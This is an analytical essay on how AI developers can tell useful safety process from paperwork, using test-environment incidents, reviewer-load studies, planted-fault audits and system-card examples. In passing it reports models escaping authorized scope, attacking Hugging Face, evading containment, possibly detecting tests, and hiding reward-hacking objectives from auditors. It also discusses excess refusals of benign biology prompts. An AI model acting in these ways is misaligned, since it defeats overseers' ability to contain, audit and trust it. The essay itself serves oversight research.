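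OpenAI itself made a similar point, but only after the release. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 9 September, six days after publication, the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. Readers need that information to judge whether training had in effect prepared the model for the tests, and it would have been more useful before the launch.

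The strongest evidence against the prediction came later that month. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal safety tests. The company's statement in November that stricter requirements were slowing releases is also evidence against the prediction.

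These few cases can't show how often reviews stop releases. That would require knowing how many releases each company reviewed and what it changed or cancelled as a result. Even if there were few changes or cancellations, that wouldn't prove the reviews were ineffective, because developers who expect a strict review will fix many problems beforehand.

The rival explanation fits these cases better. It predicts that launches will go ahead where no rule blocks them and that a clear rule will have some effect. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite unease about its behaviour, which was not formal grounds for stopping the launch, and slowed Astra when a written threshold required it to. But OpenAI might have slowed Astra even without a framework. By August 2026, it had just had a serious incident, and later that month Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

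### When AI writes faster than people can read

Many construction firms have method statements that nobody reads. AI could make this much worse because it can write a 60-page document in minutes, while people still read at the same speed. There is little direct evidence about AI-written safety documents, but software companies already have a comparable problem with code.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By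 the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and output per engineer had almost doubled.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. For example, a reviewer who spends ten hours a week on 20 changes has half an hour for each. With 40 changes, the same reviewer has to find another ten hours or give each change fifteen minutes.

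An approval without comment may be surface compliance, or the code may have been fine. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later had to undo, or in fixes after merging. This could mean that the lost scrutiny was never worth much, which would make part of code review clutter, but code review also helps colleagues learn how a program works, and some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the researchers see its gains in output as an upper limit, not an industry average.

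Using AI to review the code may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. It describes how the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In the survey, developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the worst backlogs may have been the most likely to try AI review.

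Unread safety documents are more worrying than unread code. A company can run code and see whether it fails, and can usually undo a bad change, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may cause no visible trouble until the model does something dangerous.

Anthropic's training environments are closer to the subject. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing them faster than its systems could vet them. Software flagged suspicious environments, and a person then decided whether each flag was right. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This fits the prediction, except that the reviewers were judging training tasks instead of reading reports. It also fits the rival explanation, because the company's criteria for dismissing a warning were too loose, and it is now tightening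 them.

Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues, had too much to read. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they say they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Because they disclosed this, readers can discount the findings accordingly. Someone who relied on AI in the same way for an internal safety report might not disclose it.

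### Heavily guarded products, lightly guarded tests

The incidents suggest that the developers had plenty of safeguards but applied fewer of them to their tests. OpenAI's customers used models with classifiers, protective instructions and automatic review of risky actions, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had none of these. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and had tightened the isolation of much of its own computing. Anthropic now says this work missed evaluations, above all those run by other companies.

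AI developers safeguard their products more heavily than their internal tests. This is partly because far more people use the products, and partly because a test of how dangerous a model could be has to run without some of the safeguards. The developers' mistake was to remove those safeguards without making sure that the tests' isolation could replace them. Critics of safety bureaucracy have a less simple explanation for the imbalance. Rae and Provan argue that organizations put much of their effort into safety work that outsiders can see, and customers and regulators see a product long before an internal test.

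Neither explanation covers everything. Anthropic audited the models involved in its incidents for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, but it says in its later assessment that the audits did not reveal problems this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise it can't solve within the rules. The audits were a formal process, and there is no sign that staff carried them out carelessly. Staff didn't yet know which test would reveal the problem, so changing the amount of paperwork would not necessarily have helped.

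Showing that clutter contributed to the incidents would require evidence that paperwork displaced the missing checks, for instance that engineers who could have verified Anthropic's test environment were busy drafting a Risk Report. Neither company mentions anything like this in its account of its incident, though a company is unlikely to blame its own safety reports for a security failure. Karnofsky has complained that compliance can take up safety staff's time, but he was writing about Anthropic's old policy, several months before the July disclosures. The people who set up and monitored the tests would be better witnesses, particularly if they could say what other work they had that week.

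## How to tell substantive safety process from clutter at an AI developer

An engineer who runs dangerous tests can list the safety tasks that filled the week, but someone has to examine each task to tell whether it was clutter. Raheemy and colleagues point out that even a useful task can have wasteful parts.

### Five questions about one activity

A reviewer can ask the same five questions about a test, a form, a meeting or a report. The two activities in the table are invented.

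| Question | Checking that a test environment is sealed | Writing a monthly safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard is it for? | A model under test reaches real systems | AI risk in general |
| Which decision does it inform? | Whether to start the test | None that anyone can name |
| Who uses the result? | The engineer who starts the test | A mailing list of 60 managers |
| What result would change the decision? | The environment connects to an outside address | Nobody knows |
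| How much staff time does it take? | 20 minutes for each of 100 tests, or 33 hours a year | Two days a month for three people, or 72 working days a year |

The summary may still be worth fixing. It would be more useful, and probably take less time, if it listed the three most serious unresolved faults and went to the person who decides on releases.

The fourth question is usually the most revealing, provided people answer it before they see the result. Anthropic already uses a version of it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company may skip some laborious studies of models that don't advance the frontier of capability, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. One such study is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Skipping it is sensible if less laborious tests can reliably show that the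 model is no more capable than its predecessors.

The same question also helps identify tests that are no longer useful. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and that the company is "going on vibes". A saturated test takes as long to run as before but can hardly change a decision. Dropping it would save time, but without a harder test, the company would have only its staff's judgement.

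A reviewer counting the staff time a process takes should include time spent waiting and note when the work is due. A two-hour form is more disruptive on the day before a release, when it takes people away from the final test results, than in a quiet week.

An activity that fails all five questions may still be needed to satisfy a court or a customer, but the company should not count it as protection.

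### Seven indicators

A good answer on paper doesn't show that an activity works that way in practice. The indicators below draw on accidents, trials and successful programmes in older industries and on AI developers' own record. Nobody has tested whether developers that do well on them have fewer accidents, so the indicators are better for finding problems than for ranking companies.

| Indicator | Good sign | Bad sign | Can outsiders check it? |
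|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | Before testing a model, the company writes down which result triggers which safeguard | It redefines the threshold after seeing the results | Largely, if it publishes dated versions of its policy |
| Authority to delay | Someone with no deadline can stop a release, and has done so without suffering for it | Reviewers can only comment | Partly, because policies name the people who decide but not the pressure on them |
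| Tested configuration matches the deployed one | Staff test the safeguards that customers get, and test again after changing them | The results come from an older version or a different set-up | Partly, by testing the public product |
| Findings closed by changing the system | Staff change the model or its environment, then repeat the test that failed | They close the finding with a reminder or a new document | Partly, by repeating published tests |
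| Outputs read and used | A reader can name a decision that a report changed | Only authors and auditors open the report | Rarely |
| Technical staff's objections recorded and answered | The record gives the objection, the answer and the name of the person who decided | The minutes of every meeting report general agreement | Rarely, unless staff or outside reviewers can publish |
| Requirements retired with reasons | A log explains each removal and what now controls the hazard | Requirements vanish without comment, or nobody ever removes one | Yes for public policies, no for internal rules |

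Each of these signs can mislead.

A safety threshold set in advance can be wrong, and a company that discovers this should change it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons harder to cross. It used to cover models that could significantly help people develop such weapons, and now covers only models that could substitute for scarce experts. He points out that Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated research under changes to the policy, so readers can at least find them. They still can't tell whether anyone at the company had seen a result that would have crossed the old threshold before it was changed.

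**Authority to delay.** If a reviewer has never delayed anything, the teams may be preparing well or the reviewer may be afraid to object. A delay isn't always evidence of a working safety process either, because a company short of computing power may prefer to blame safety. The release that OpenAI shelved in September is better evidence than most delays, since the reported reason was the model's behaviour in specific tests. People inside a company can learn more by asking how often reviewers send work back and what happened to the last reviewer who did.

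The configuration a developer tests has to match the claim the test is meant to support, but it may deliberately differ from the deployed product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of how the model behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Such tests show what the model might do if those safeguards failed, but not how well the finished product resists misuse.

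A document that matches a system's behavior at launch can also become outdated. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has 542 biology prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts for ordinary users and answer the benign and borderline ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that when SecureBio repeated the test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of hazardous prompts had risen from 46% to 74%. Almost all the refusals now came from a filter outside the model. This change was in the safe direction, but a system card written at launch would not have shown a later change in either direction.

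**Closed findings.** Some findings need a new rule, for example when nobody knows who may stop a test. A technical repair may remove only the symptom. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in a containment test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than two earlier Claude models. That suggests a real change in the model, but an 85% fall could mean a drop from 20% of runs to 3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. The model may also have recognized that it was being tested. An outside evaluator could repeat the test with scenarios that Anthropic's staff had never seen.

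The best way to check whether a report is useful is to ask its intended readers what they did differently because of the last one. A log of who opened a report doesn't show who read it. One participant in a study by Raheemy and colleagues said, "Once we upload this to the system, we do not look at it." An unread report may still have helped its author find a weak safeguard, and a few documents, such as emergency plans, can be worth having even if nobody opens them for years.

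**Objections.** When nobody objects, staff may agree or may be afraid to speak, and a long list of answered objections may contain only the easy ones. Writing an objection down is not enough, since the concerns of the Nimrod force's staff were recorded in notes but dismissed as emotive. The person who objected should see the answer and be able to add whether it deals with the problem. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude's own review of the alignment risk assessment. Outsiders can read that review, but they can't learn from it what the engineers thought.

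A developer's published reason for dropping a rule may explain why the rule was a nuisance without showing that dropping it is safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, after a change Anthropic made in August 2026, the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure measures the relief to users, but judging the risk also requires knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

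### Measuring whether a sign-off carries information

A sign-off is evidence that a model is safe only if reviewers are less likely to approve an unsafe model than a safe one. The table compares two hypothetical reviews, assuming that 10% of the models that reach each review are unsafe.

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe models it passes | 98% | 95% |
| Share of unsafe models it passes | 95% | 30% |
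| Share of all models it passes | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| Chance that a model it passes is unsafe | 9.7% | 3.4% |
| Chance that a model it blocks is unsafe | 22% | 61% |

An example with 1,000 models, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, shows where these figures come from. The weak review passes 882 safe models and 95 unsafe ones, so 9.7% of the 977 models it passes are unsafe. Since 10% of all the models are unsafe, a manager who ignored the review would be almost as well informed. The strong review passes 855 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, so only 3.4% of the models it passes are unsafe.

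If *p* is the share of models that are unsafe before the review, *u* the share of unsafe models it passes and *s* the share of safe models it passes, then:

chance that a passed model is unsafe = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

When *u* and *s* are equal, the answer is *p* and the sign-off carries no information, however often the review blocks a release. A reviewer who rejected 11.5% of models at random would match the strong review's rejection rate but leave the risk at 10%.

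A second signature adds information only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first. Requiring a model to pass two strong reviews with independent errors lowers the risk to about 1.1%, but the risk stays at 3.4% if the second reviewer just reads the first one's conclusion and agrees.

Even 3.4% is about one model in 29, which may be far too many if the harm could be catastrophic. A company might then need a better review, or stronger containment to limit the damage from an unsafe model that passes.

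### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company can't calculate *u* from its own releases, because it doesn't know which of the models it approved were unsafe. It can estimate *u* by giving reviewers cases in which someone else has planted faults.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems used to train such models, and to conceal this. They asked four teams that did not know the objective to look for anything worrying, and three identified the objective. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result suggests that reviewers' access may matter as much as their diligence.

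Later work used many more models. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers compared different sets of tools by giving them to an AI agent that investigated the models. The most effective tools used other models to write widely varied prompts for the model under investigation.

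Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training the models better to avoid detection made auditing harder still. A detection rate therefore applies only to the set of faults used to measure it. If reviewers catch 90% of easy faults and 20% of hard ones, they will catch 55% in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 34% in real work where four faults in five are hard.

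AuditBench measures how well an AI investigator finds a behaviour, but a company also needs to know how well its release panel works. The panel usually sees a written summary and can miss a problem that the investigators found. A company could test the panel by planting faults in the documents it reviews, such as an omitted test failure, results from a different version of the model than the one due for release, or a threshold changed since the last review.

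Reviewers should know that the company tests them with fake files, but not which files are fake. One person outside the panel needs to keep a list of the planted faults and make sure none affects a real release. The test also needs sound files, because a panel that rejects everything would catch every fault. A fault should count as caught only if the panel's response would have stopped or changed the release, not if a reviewer merely commented on it.

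Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a panel catches 14 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of its catch rate is 70%, as in the strong review, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If the panel passes 95% of safe models and 10% of models are unsafe, the chance that a model it approves is unsafe could be from 1.4% to 6%. Even so, 20 faults are enough to distinguish this panel from the weak review, which would catch only about one of them.

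### Two parts of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's system card, Anthropic links a finding about chemical and biological weapons to particular safeguards, but it states no consequence of its finding about surveillance and influence operations.

The weapons finding does well on the five questions. The hazards are specific because the card separates known weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2), the two weapons thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and is releasing it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5. The finding therefore informs a decision about safeguards, and the people who approve the release and configure the filters use it.

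The summary is less clear about what result would have changed the decision. For CB-2, Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out the classification for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Progress on those weaknesses would presumably have mattered, but the summary doesn't specify how much would have been enough.

Hardly any test result could have changed the CB-1 classification. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be sure whether a model crosses this threshold, and that it treats its more capable models as if they do. It adds that a model's exact position matters less once the safeguards are in place. This policy is cautious, but it means that further CB-1 tests would mainly help improve the safeguards, and Anthropic might be able to run fewer of them.

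The classification alone also can't explain the choice of safeguards. Anthropic put Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the same category, CB-1 but not CB-2, yet released Opus 5 with the standard protections of an older model and Opus 5.5 with stronger biology filters. When Opus 5 came out, Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed the stronger filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the difference, such as how close Opus 5.5 came to Mythos 5.1, but then that comparison did more to determine the safeguards than the published threshold did. A threshold written for that comparison would be easier for outsiders to check.

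Outsiders can check that the safeguards exist. In SecureBio's tests in October and November, Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous biology prompts.

The other finding is that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in tests of long conversations, on requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. The hazards are clear, since a stalker could use the model to locate someone and a government could use it to run a covert propaganda campaign. But the summary doesn't state what Anthropic decided as a result, who has to deal with the problem, or how bad the scores would have to be to delay a release.

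The surveillance test may be substantive even though the summary doesn't say what the result led to. Staff may have passed the scores to the people who train the next model, and publishing a bad result is more useful to customers than hiding it. A summary also has to omit things, so the consequence may be in the body of the card. Still, the same summary says that Anthropic temporarily accepted a wider safety margin for hacking because of the model's capabilities. One more sentence could give the consequence for surveillance by naming the responsible team, the next step and the score that would block a release.

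Readers can't answer several of the most important questions from the public text: whether the decision-makers saw the results before making up their minds, whether a worse result would have stopped the release, whether an engineer objected, and how much staff time each test took. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's alignment testing "still has limits" and names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. Naming them shows that outsiders tested the model, but not that they could have delayed its release.

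### How the examination can go wrong

A review that never blocks anything may still work as a deterrent, because teams that expect it fix problems beforehand. Planting faults to test reviewers doesn't measure this effect, because it shows only what the reviewers catch. A developer could measure it better by looking at what teams fixed in the weeks before a review, or by comparing their work with similar work that doesn't require one. If neither shows an effect, deterrence is a weak reason to keep the review.

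A redundant check may be worth keeping even if it rarely catches anything. Suppose there are ten faults a year and the first of two checks catches 99% of them. About one fault every ten years will then reach the second check. A company that watched the second check for five years would have a 60% chance of concluding that it had never been needed. Dropping it would be reasonable if the faults were minor. But if a missed fault could let a model attack other companies, one catch in ten years might easily justify keeping the check.

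People can also game the indicators. If managers reward teams for closing findings with technical changes, someone will describe a trivial edit to a settings file as a repair. If they count answered objections, the record will fill with objections that are easy to answer. Companies have had the same problem with injury rates, which is a reason not to tie bonuses to the indicators. It also helps to examine a few cases closely instead of adding up scores, and to change the planted faults before reviewers learn to recognize them.

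The most serious danger is that someone will call a constraint "clutter" to get rid of it. Raheemy and colleagues note that the people who pay for safety work, do it, audit it and benefit from it may disagree about its value. A product manager whose release is late may sincerely see a safety review as waste. The manager should then have to say whether removing the step would allow anything that it now prevents. If not, the step may be clutter, but if so, the delay is part of how the step works, and the manager has to show that what it prevents is safe.

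SecureBio's figures show the difference between removing waste from a useful control and weakening it. Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign and borderline biology prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts barely changed. Anthropic appears to have removed some unnecessary refusals without losing much protection. Over roughly a month, a competing model, Grok 4.7, also answered slightly more harmless prompts, but the share of hazardous prompts it didn't refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%. A company that measured only complaints from biologists could have counted both changes as successes.

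### Removing a step safely

Suppose an AI company requires two engineers to sign a form confirming that a test environment is sealed, and staff suspect the second signature is clutter. The company should first find out why it introduced the signature and what else controls the same hazard. If the second engineer is the only person who tests the seal by trying to connect to the internet from inside the environment, the company should keep that test, whatever it does with the form.

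An AI developer can begin a trial of the second engineer's signature without removing the requirement. For two months, the person who starts the tests decides whether each one is ready before seeing the second engineer's answer, then looks at the answer before going ahead. If the answer never changes the decision, the signature probably adds little. This takes almost no extra work and exposes nobody to extra risk.

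The company can then suspend the second signature for half of its low-risk tests, chosen at random, and keep it for all the dangerous ones. Planted faults would show how well one engineer does alone. If that engineer caught all 60 planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. With ten real faults a year, a 5% miss rate would mean missing one every two years, which might be acceptable for a test of writing style but not for a test of hacking.

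The trial needs a named owner who watches the results and can restore the signature immediately, without asking a committee. It also needs a reversal condition, written before the trial starts. For example, the signature returns if a test begins in an unsealed environment, if the single engineer misses a planted fault that the second would have caught, or if the same paperwork reappears on another form. Otherwise, people who have enjoyed the saved time will be tempted to explain away the first bad result.

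The trial should have an end date, after which the signature requirement returns unless the owner decides to remove it. If the owner removes it, the log should record the reason, the trial's results and the check that now covers the hazard, so that an engineer who later investigates a breach can find out what the company removed and how to restore it.
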